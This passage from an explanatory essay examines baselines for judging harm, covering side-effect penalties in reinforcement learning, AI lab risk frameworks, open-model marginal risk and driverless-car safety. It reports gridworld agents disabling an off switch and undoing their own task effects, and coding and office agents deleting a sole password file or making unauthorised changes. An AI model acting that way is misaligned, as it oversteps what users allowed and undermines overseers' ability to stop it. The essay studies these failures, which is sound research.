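The causal test may require trying many combinations of facts to keep fixed. With 20 other variables, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act harmed someone is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, and nobody knows a fast method for all of those. They don't expect this to matter much in practice, since most models will be small and the much faster simple test of causation will often be enough. Richens and colleagues are less optimistic. Even their model of aripiprazole has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, and a real clinical decision involves many more variables.

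*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm that provably finds every actual cause of an outcome and nothing else. This is useful for finding everything that harmed a person, not only whether one particular act did. The algorithm works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values would have led to the outcome not happening. It then checks each candidate cause against these combinations, so it doesn't need to try every alternative value. In the worst case, the number of checks still grows as 3ᵃ, where *a* is the number of variables that influence the outcome. That is about 59,000 checks for 10 variables and 3.5 billion for 20.

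In tests on randomly generated models with yes-or-no variables, the method was practical for up to 15 variables, and Bob's crash needs only five. For larger problems, researchers have so far kept to simpler comparisons. Li and colleagues use a reference action in their work on long courses of treatment. Bellot and colleagues define a "causal harm gap" that they link to the account of Beckers and colleagues. It measures how likely a decision is to turn out badly in cases where a baseline decision turned out well, but it keeps no intermediate facts fixed, so it would not count Batman's heart attack as a harm.

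## Baselines in agents trained to avoid side effects

The definitions proposed by Richens and colleagues and by Beckers and colleagues need a utility for each person whom an action affects. An older approach in reinforcement learning needs no such utilities. Instead, the designer chooses a baseline state of the world, and the agent loses reward for departing from it. Designers want this penalty because they can't list in advance everything an agent shouldn't break. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the idea to the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so a large change is probably bad.

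Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a DeepMind paper that they later expanded, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the world has departed from the baseline, and β sets how heavily the agent is penalized for a departure. Suppose the agent loses 5 points in total for breaking something. When crossing a room, it will go around a vase if the shortcut through it would gain only 1 point, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette if the omelette earns 50 points.

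The designer must choose both the baseline and the measure *d*. Krakovna and colleagues examine the two choices separately because each can cause its own kind of bad behaviour.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It is close to the temporal account's comparison and has a similar fault, because it penalizes the agent for changes the agent didn't cause. In a small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once she eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives a precise test for it. A side-effect term creates an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task could score better on that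 term than it would by following the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats her sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop her. Suppose instead that the belt carries a vase that will break at the far end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. It can end the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

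The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, in the same step as it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Immerman restricts his do-nothing baseline to the period of the act for a similar reason, to stop the agent's earlier conduct from distorting the comparison.

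The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When the vase eventually breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that last step, so the agent is never penalized. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating what would happen if the agent stayed inactive after putting the vase on the belt, and what would happen if it had never put the vase there. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized for the difference as soon as it puts the vase down.

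### Measuring the departure

One measure of departure from the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Its weakness is that any irreversible change brings the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred more.

Their alternative, *relative reachability*, looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline and asks how many it has lost:

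*d* = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*))

In the undiscounted version, *R* is 1 if the agent can reach *s* at all and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, states further away count for less. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away counts for about 0.90.

A room with two vases has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the baseline is the room with both intact, all four are reachable from it. After the agent breaks the first vase, it can reach only two states, so *d* = 2/4. The penalty now grows with the damage, because after the agent breaks both vases it can reach only one state, and *d* rises to 3/4.

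The same calculation gives a different result from the counterfactual comparative account in cases of preemption. Suppose the second vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, and the agent saves it by breaking the first. One vase is broken either way, so if the vases are equally valuable, there is no harm under the counterfactual comparative account. Relative reachability still gives 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken, and under this measure gaining access to another state doesn't offset that loss.

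*Attainable utility*, a related measure from Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of other goals. It measures how much the agent's action has changed the score the agent could achieve on each goal. Either measure can count only losses as departures, as in the formula above, or count gains too.

### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in four gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Two were the sushi and vase worlds. In the third, a box blocked the agent's way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, and a slightly longer route pushed it aside. In the fourth, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before the agent reached its goal.

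| World | Behaviour to avoid | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking away the customer's dish | Only unreachability passed | All measures passed | All measures passed |
| Vase | Putting the vase back on the belt | All measures passed | Most versions failed | All measures passed |
| Box | Pushing the box into the corner | All but unreachability passed | All but unreachability passed | All but unreachability passed |
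| Off switch | Disabling the switch | All measures passed | Relative reachability and attainable utility failed if they counted only losses | Not run |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent penalised for unreachability passed the sushi test, but the penalty had no influence on its behaviour. The agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. An agent with no penalty also left the sushi alone most of the time, because both routes to its goal were equally long. With the same baseline, penalties based on relative reachability or attainable utility made the agent do worse than it did with no penalty.

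In the vase world, an agent using undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline, provided the measure counted only losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version doesn't penalise it and the agent has no reason to undo it. Krakovna and colleagues list this combination among the best in the first three worlds, but it failed the fourth, where the agent disabled the off switch. This is probably because staying on gives the agent more options than the baseline does, and a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalise that. With the same baseline, agents using versions that also counted gains left the switch alone, but all of them failed the vase test.

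No measure passed all four tests with the starting-state baseline or the inaction baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed the three tests that Krakovna and colleagues ran with the stepwise baseline. They didn't run the fourth with that baseline because their method of projecting both worlds forward assumed that nothing happens by chance.

The tests also favoured the penalties. For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safe performance that the agent never saw. A pass therefore shows that some value of β produces the right behaviour in that world, but not that a designer without such a measure would find it.

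### When undoing an effect is right

In a 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Krakovna argued that the stepwise baseline has a deeper problem, which projecting both worlds forward doesn't fix. An agent is driving along a straight road with a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving by default. When the agent accelerates, the projection includes the car hitting the pedestrian, and the agent is penalized for that in full. From then on, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so braking doesn't reduce the penalty and would probably add to it, because braking departs from the default. With the inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent has a reason to stop.

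Braking here and closing the front door after leaving for the shops are both forms of offsetting. Offsetting is bad when it reverses the purpose of the task, as with the vase, but good when it deals with the effects of a step that was only a means to that purpose. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds. Krakovna therefore suggested returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward, so that the agent receives reward for as long as the vase is safe instead of only once for moving it.

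Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. Second, many tasks have no state that counts as finished. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the problem of offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

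### Worlds that change by themselves

All these baselines are easiest to apply when the world would otherwise stay still or change predictably. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns in certain places. Fragile green patterns lie in its way, but its reward does not depend on whether it spares them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

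When a level changes at random, there is no single state that would have existed had the agent done nothing. If you run the level twice without the agent, the yellow cells end up in different places, so a comparison with either run would count random differences as the agent's effects. Pitcovski and Peet raise a similar difficulty about the nearest possible worlds. Wainwright and Eckersley respond by comparing distributions. They let the level run for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, do the same for a copy in which it never acted, and compare how often each type of cell occupied each place. Even with this method, an agent that doesn't touch any yellow cells appears to have disturbed them by about 10%.

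They used this comparison only to score agents. For training, they tried a starting-state penalty, which lowered the agent's reward for each cell that differed from its original condition. In still levels, a moderate penalty reduced the damage somewhat, while a large one made agents so inactive that they never finished. In levels with spawners, penalized agents did much worse at their tasks. They also damaged the yellow patterns more than agents with no penalty did, because destroying new growth brought the grid closer to its starting state. The sushi problem involves the same kind of interference, but here nobody designed the environment to produce it.

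Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents in SafeLife with an attainable utility penalty, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. On the task with spawners, their agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing. On two of the three still tasks, the starting-state penalty prevented more damage than attainable utility did, but its agent earned less reward. This is to be expected, since in a still world the starting state and the inaction state are the same. The two penalties also measured departure differently, so the result with spawners can't be attributed to the baseline alone. When Turner and colleagues increased the penalty for departures far enough, their agent stopped moving altogether.

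Lindner and colleagues think that chaos makes it hard to choose a suitable penalty for side effects. If even an ordinary movement eventually changes the weather, every action leads to an outcome far from the inaction baseline. A high penalty for departing from that baseline then produces an agent that does nothing, while a low one produces an agent that ignores real damage.

### What has followed

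These early results, from 2018 to 2020, come from simulated worlds of at most a few hundred squares. Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent receives a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for any action that leaves it with worse prospects than doing nothing would.

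In one layout the occupied vat stood in the agent's path. An agent with only the task reward smashed it to get through, and so rescued the person 98.7% of the time. With the side-effect penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%, and across all four layouts with someone in a vat it ranged from 0% to 0.3%. Because the baseline is doing nothing, the penalty applies to smashing a vat but not to leaving the person inside. Tong and colleagues then added a term that compares the trapped person's prospects with the same baseline and counts gains as well as losses. The rescue rate rose to between 99.5% and 99.8%. The baseline had not changed, so the improvement came from giving the agent credit for benefits to somebody else.

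*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by having several overseers score each proposed action against a cautious alternative, such as deferring to a human or doing nothing.

Recent tests of side effects in language-model agents instead use what the user authorised as the reference point. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, count an action as overeager if it goes beyond what the request allows and either changes something or reads sensitive data. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding products tested deleted the passwords.

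Across 500 scenarios, Qu and colleagues found overeager actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three of the products, depending on the product and its model. The fourth, which asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. Stating the limits in the request also greatly reduced overeager actions. On matched scenarios, one product's rate rose from 0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the paragraph that said what the user consented to.

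*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the" email when two messages fit the description. No changes were authorised for those tasks, so the agent complied only if it changed nothing and asked. On the clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. When three of the models were told to seek confirmation, they made 52% to 71% fewer unauthorised changes, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents also modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases.

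Checking an agent's changes against a list of permissions avoids having to work out what would have happened without the agent. But *Task Success Is Not Enough* acknowledges that this doesn't measure harm. A helpful comment on the wrong ticket counts against the agent even if nobody minds, and an authorised change doesn't count against it however much damage it does.

### Doing nothing in a process that others rely on

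In the gridworlds, doing nothing is safe because the agent isn't responsible for anything, but this changes once the agent is driving a moving car. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that an agent with the stepwise baseline might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash at any moment, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues observe that the inaction baseline has the same fault if the agent took over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

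"Doing nothing" can also mean two things. Krakovna and colleagues define it as a policy of inaction by an agent that is present, which has the same effect as switching the agent off. Earlier, in 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used it to mean that nobody had ever turned the agent on. The difference matters a great deal when the agent has replaced someone, though hardly at all for a robot crossing a room.

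Suppose an agent keeps a freezer of 1,000 vaccine doses cold by adjusting the cooling every few minutes, a job a technician used to do. One night the agent defrosts the freezer at the wrong time and spoils 100 doses.

| Baseline | What happens to the doses in it | Penalty for the 100 spoiled doses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | All 1,000 are intact | Yes, but also for every dose a nurse uses |
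| The agent was present but never acted | All spoil on the first day | None |
| The agent skipped only its latest action, then stayed inactive | All spoil soon afterwards | Almost none |
| Nobody ever installed the agent | The technician keeps all 1,000 cold | Yes |

Only the last baseline gives a sensible answer, and it becomes less reliable with time. After five years the technician may have retired, and the hospital may have built its whole vaccination programme around the agent. It is then very hard to estimate how many doses there would have been if nobody had installed the agent.

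The designer could instead compare the agent with a policy known to be safe, such as following the road or holding the freezer at the right temperature. Lindner and colleagues mention this option but warn that writing such a policy takes expert knowledge and isn't always feasible. Using one also changes the purpose of the baseline. In reply to a comment on her post, Krakovna explained that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes it as a reference point for measuring impact, not for judging how well the agent performs. Keeping the doses cold is a standard of performance, so a designer who adopts it as the baseline has decided what the agent owes the people who depend on it. The penalty was attractive partly because it seemed to make such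 decisions unnecessary.

Tests based on authorisation are not enough either. If the agent stops controlling the freezer, it makes no unauthorised change, so only a separate check on whether it did its job would detect the failure. Deferring to a human is a better fallback than stopping if someone who knows how to run the freezer is still there.

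## Baselines in the rules for released AI systems

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models treats refusal as a safe baseline only for a short list of extreme cases. Refusal looks like a safe baseline for chatbots more generally because a person whose request is declined is usually no worse off than before, whereas vaccine doses spoil if the agent running their freezer does nothing.

### Refusal and freely available information

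The list consists of "hard constraints", which forbid Claude to help with things like weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever reason a user gives. Anthropic notes that Claude can always obey all of them at once, because "the null action of refusal" never breaks any. The constraints restrict Claude's own actions but do not give it the goal of preventing disasters. Anthropic accepts the awkward consequence that Claude should not undermine human oversight of AI even to stop someone else's bioweapons attack.

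Outside that list, Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice". A refusal can leave someone without information they need or delay legitimate work. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh these effects whether or not they count as harms, so it doesn't have to decide whether withholding a benefit is a harm, as in the case where Batman keeps the golf clubs he had meant to give Robin.

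In the January 2026 text, one of the eight considerations for weighing a potential harm is "the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions", and the example is a request for freely available information. This is the comparison that the counterfactual comparative account makes, but here it is only one factor among several. Another factor is whether Claude is the proximate cause of the harm, which a purely counterfactual test would ignore. (In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the constitution on its website as the final authority on its vision for Claude, though it covers only the mainline, general-access models.)

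Anthropic illustrates the factor with a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because Claude's answer works more like a policy than a single choice. If five of them mean harm but could all find the answer with a search engine, answering adds almost nothing to the danger, and refusing withholds a safety warning from the other 995. For some tasks the possible damage is so great that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

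The comparison doesn't cover every reason for caution, however. If a user asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant even if the instructions are available elsewhere, because giving them readily "isn't in line with its character". That reason doesn't depend on any baseline. Availability elsewhere also doesn't reduce what Anthropic calls liability harms, which the company suffers specifically because Claude, rather than another AI or a person, did something.

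"Freely available" also does not specify a date. Presumably it means available when the user asks, so the baseline rises whenever someone publishes something new. It is unclear whether an answer from a rival's free chatbot would count as freely available. If it would, one permissive chatbot could lower the counterfactual impact of every other chatbot's answers.

### Danger measured from a fixed year

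OpenAI instead fixes the date of its baseline in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. The second version dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI also applies parts of it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with California's and the European Union's rules on advanced AI.

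Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. The comparison is with unlimited access to the "baseline of tools available in 2021", according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that quotes the thresholds. A model that reaches High must have security controls and, if OpenAI offers it to the public, safeguards against misuse.

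Suppose that novices given the tools of 2021 complete 10% of the steps in some dangerous procedure. Models released in 2024, 2025 and 2026 raise that to 25%, 40% and 55%. Suppose also that an increase of at least 20 percentage points counts as meaningful. The verdict on the 2026 model then depends on the baseline year:

| Baseline | Steps completed without the 2026 model | Added by the 2026 model | Verdict |
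|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 45 points | High |
| Tools of 2024 | 25% | 30 points | High |
| Tools of 2025 | 40% | 15 points | Below High |

If each release became the baseline for the next, no model would reach the threshold, because each adds only 15 points to what its predecessor made possible. But over several releases, novices would still have gone from completing a tenth of the procedure to more than half of it. Similarly, Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis patients did badly because their doctors took each new treatment as the baseline for the next.

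OpenAI calls this assistance counterfactual, but its baseline is the tools available in 2021, not what would happen if it withheld the model. If OpenAI withheld the 2026 model in the example, novices could still use the 2025 one and complete 40% of the steps. Because 2021 came before ChatGPT, the comparison removes nearly all of today's chatbots at once and measures what they make possible together. That is a good way to find out how dangerous a tool is, but it doesn't measure how much danger one more release would add. As capable models spread, more of them will count as High for abilities that anyone can already get elsewhere.

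The High threshold for AI self-improvement uses a different baseline year, 2024. A model reaches it if its effect, relative to OpenAI researchers' 2024 baseline, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The baseline therefore includes any help they already had from AI that year. If OpenAI moved the baseline to a year when all its researchers had such an assistant, a model that supplied one would add nothing.

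OpenAI also uses a comparison with the past to decide which dangers to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability is relevant only if the danger it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The novelty requirement might also exclude an old danger that AI makes a little worse each year, unless OpenAI counts a large enough increase in scale as novel.

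### What one more release adds

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging such models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what exists already. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the framework in six steps:

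1. Specify the threat, including who might misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of how much risk the release would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An earlier policy brief, also summarised in the proceedings, named two possible baselines for open models: closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and technologies that existed before open or closed models. Suppose 1,000 criminals attempt the same cyberattack each year, and ten would succeed with ordinary hacking tools, 14 with help from a closed model and 15 with help from an open one. The open model adds one successful attack a year compared with the closed model, and five compared with ordinary hacking tools.

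The third and fifth steps matter because the figures can change after a release. If the developer of the closed model learns to spot the criminals and block their accounts, successful attacks using its model might fall from 14 to 11. Nobody can recall published weights, so the open model would still allow 15, and its marginal risk compared with the closed model would rise from one attack to four.

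When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier work on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to say how much risk open models add beyond existing technologies. They think many disagreements about misuse arise because researchers have studied different steps under different assumptions. A researcher who shows that a model will describe how to grow a pathogen has studied the threat, but has not yet shown any marginal risk, because a library book might have helped just as much.

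The case for the marginal test rests largely on the fact that anyone deciding whether to release or ban a model needs to know what the decision will change. If a ban would leave attackers as capable as before, it protects nobody and gives up the benefits that Kapoor and colleagues attribute to open models, such as innovation, competition and a wider distribution of power. The test also keeps people from treating a new technology as dangerous for doing what older ones already do. It is much less convincing as a way to decide who is responsible for damage that several developers make possible.

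### When rivals have released something similar

OpenAI allows for a baseline that includes its rivals' systems. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the framework's second version, OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a press report, quotes four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

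OpenAI therefore uses two baselines. It decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with the tools of 2021, but it can decide whether weaker safeguards are acceptable by considering how much risk they would add after a rival's release. A model could count as High against the first baseline even if removing some of its safeguards would count as adding almost no risk against the second.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's block 60%. If everyone whom OpenAI blocks can use the rival's model instead, OpenAI could block only 65% without adding much risk, and would still be more protective than the rival. The clause can't start a decline in safeguards, since it applies only after another developer has been careless. But if every developer adopted it, the rest would only have to be more protective than the least careful one.

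The argument also assumes that the rival's system would exist anyway, which is not always true. In a distillation attack, one company secretly collects large numbers of answers from another's model, often through fraudulent accounts, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes overseas laboratories copying leading American models in this way and releasing the results without equally strong safeguards. Its example is Zhipu, a Chinese developer that Anthropic accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

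Suppose a kind of cyberattack would cause 2 units of damage a year if neither model existed, 10 with only the copy and 11 with both. If the baseline includes the copy, the original model adds 1 unit. But the copy would not exist without the original, so releasing the original added 9. Richens and colleagues would call the 1 unit the direct effect and the 9 units the total effect. A developer that has not yet released its model should consider the total effect. Once the copy is in circulation, withdrawing the original would prevent only 1 unit of damage a year.

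Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, reports early evidence that new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. If so, a developer can partly control whether a similar system exists, and it should answer for failing to protect its model from copying.

The argument from similar systems can clear every developer, even when they work independently. Suppose three developers each release a model, and any one of the models is enough to enable the same 100 units of damage a year. If one developer had held back, the damage would still have been 100, so each developer's marginal contribution is 0. If all three had held back, there would have been no damage. As with the two gunmen, the damage is overdetermined, and the test attributes none of it to anybody. On Feit's theory of plural harm, the three releases together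 harm the victims, but each developer can still truthfully say that its own release made no difference.

Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, but partial overlap has a similar effect. If one model leads to 60 units of damage, two lead to 80 and three lead to 90, then removing any one of the three reduces the total by 10. The three marginal contributions add up to 30, so 60 of the 90 units are not attributed to any model.

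The test's result also depends on where the developers start. If none of the three has released a model, the first to do so adds 100 units, so each has a strong reason to wait. If the other two have already released theirs, the third has no such reason. A developer can reduce the 100 units by predicting that a rival will release a similar model soon. If the rival would have done so in three months, going first adds only three months of damage, or 25 units. But the rival may be planning its release because it has made the same prediction about the first developer, in which case the two predictions make each other true.

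The marginal test can still be correct, because it measures the effect of one decision by one developer. A regulator with authority over all three developers can apply the same test to a rule that binds them all. The baseline is then a world with none of the models, and permitting them adds 100 units. If the overlap is complete, a government that can bind only two of the three developers prevents nothing, and companies that object to its rule on those grounds would be right about its effects. That would be a good argument for an agreement that also covers the third developer, but not for the claim that nobody caused the damage.

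### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have measured results, and the usual baseline is a human driver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, or 841 fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Fortune reported in November that the analysis covered more than 270 million miles and used comparable human drivers as the baseline.

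If 841 is 82% of the crashes that human drivers would have had, they would have had about 1,026, and Waymo's cars had about 185. The verdict on those 185 depends on the comparison:

| Baseline | Injury crashes in it | Verdict on Waymo's driving |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers cover the same miles | About 1,026 | Benefit of about 841 fewer crashes |
| Nobody makes the journeys | About 0 | Harm of about 185 more crashes |
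| What would have happened to each victim | Different for each person | Probably a harm to most of those hurt |

The first comparison depends on which human drivers we choose. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If a sober and attentive driver would have had half as many injury crashes, the baseline falls to about 513 crashes and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 64%. Someone who thinks other road users are entitled to the safety of a careful driver would use the lower figure, even though most passengers would not otherwise have had such a driver.

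An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference than Waymo did. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. The study covered far fewer miles than Waymo's own analysis, so the two percentages need not conflict. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the general result. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that driverless crash data are much harder to sort through than human crash data. Even so, both analyses found a much lower crash rate for Waymo, and only a very large error in the human baseline would reverse that result.

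Under the second comparison, Waymo's driving is harmful if even one crash would not have happened without it, however safe it becomes. By the same standard, human drivers would have done more than five times as much harm over the same miles. This baseline still has some merit, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a train or stayed at home. If humans would have driven only half of Waymo's miles, with no crashes on the rest, the baseline is about 513 crashes and Waymo avoided about 328 of them. Waymo would have increased the number of injury crashes only if its cars replaced human driving on fewer than about 18% of their miles.

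Neither total determines whether a particular victim was harmed. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, Maria, and breaks her leg. If a human had driven the same passenger, the car would probably have reached the crossing a few seconds earlier or later, and Maria would have crossed safely. The counterfactual comparative account then implies that the crash harmed her. The 841 crashes that didn't happen don't change this, because most of their victims would have been other people.

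As with medical trials, the totals only set limits on how many people ended up worse off. Assume for simplicity that each crash injures one person. At one extreme, human drivers would have hurt everyone whom Waymo cars hurt, so the switch to driverless cars left nobody worse off and spared 841 people. At the other extreme, human drivers would have hurt none of them, so the switch injured 185 people who would have been safe and spared 1,026 who would have been hurt. The truth is probably close to the second extreme, because small differences in timing decide who is in a car's way.

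Both extremes have the same net benefit, but they differ for someone who penalises harm as Richens and colleagues propose. If human driving is the default action, the switch is acceptable at the first extreme however averse to harm that person is. At the second, it is acceptable only if the harm penalty, λ, is below about 4.5, since 1,026 is about 5.5 times 185. Someone who thought it six times as important to avoid injuring a person as to spare someone else a similar injury would have to keep the human drivers and accept 841 more crashes. The limit would be higher if serious crashes counted for more, because Waymo's advantage is larger for those crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's figure.

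A transport regulator has good reason to use the first comparison, much like Hare's safety official, whose job was to reduce injuries to whoever turned out to have an accident. A court hearing Maria's claim would ask about her leg. She may also have gained from the switch before the crash, if cars that crash less often had lowered her risk each time she crossed a road. That gain is compatible with the crash having harmed her, because the switch and the crash are different events.
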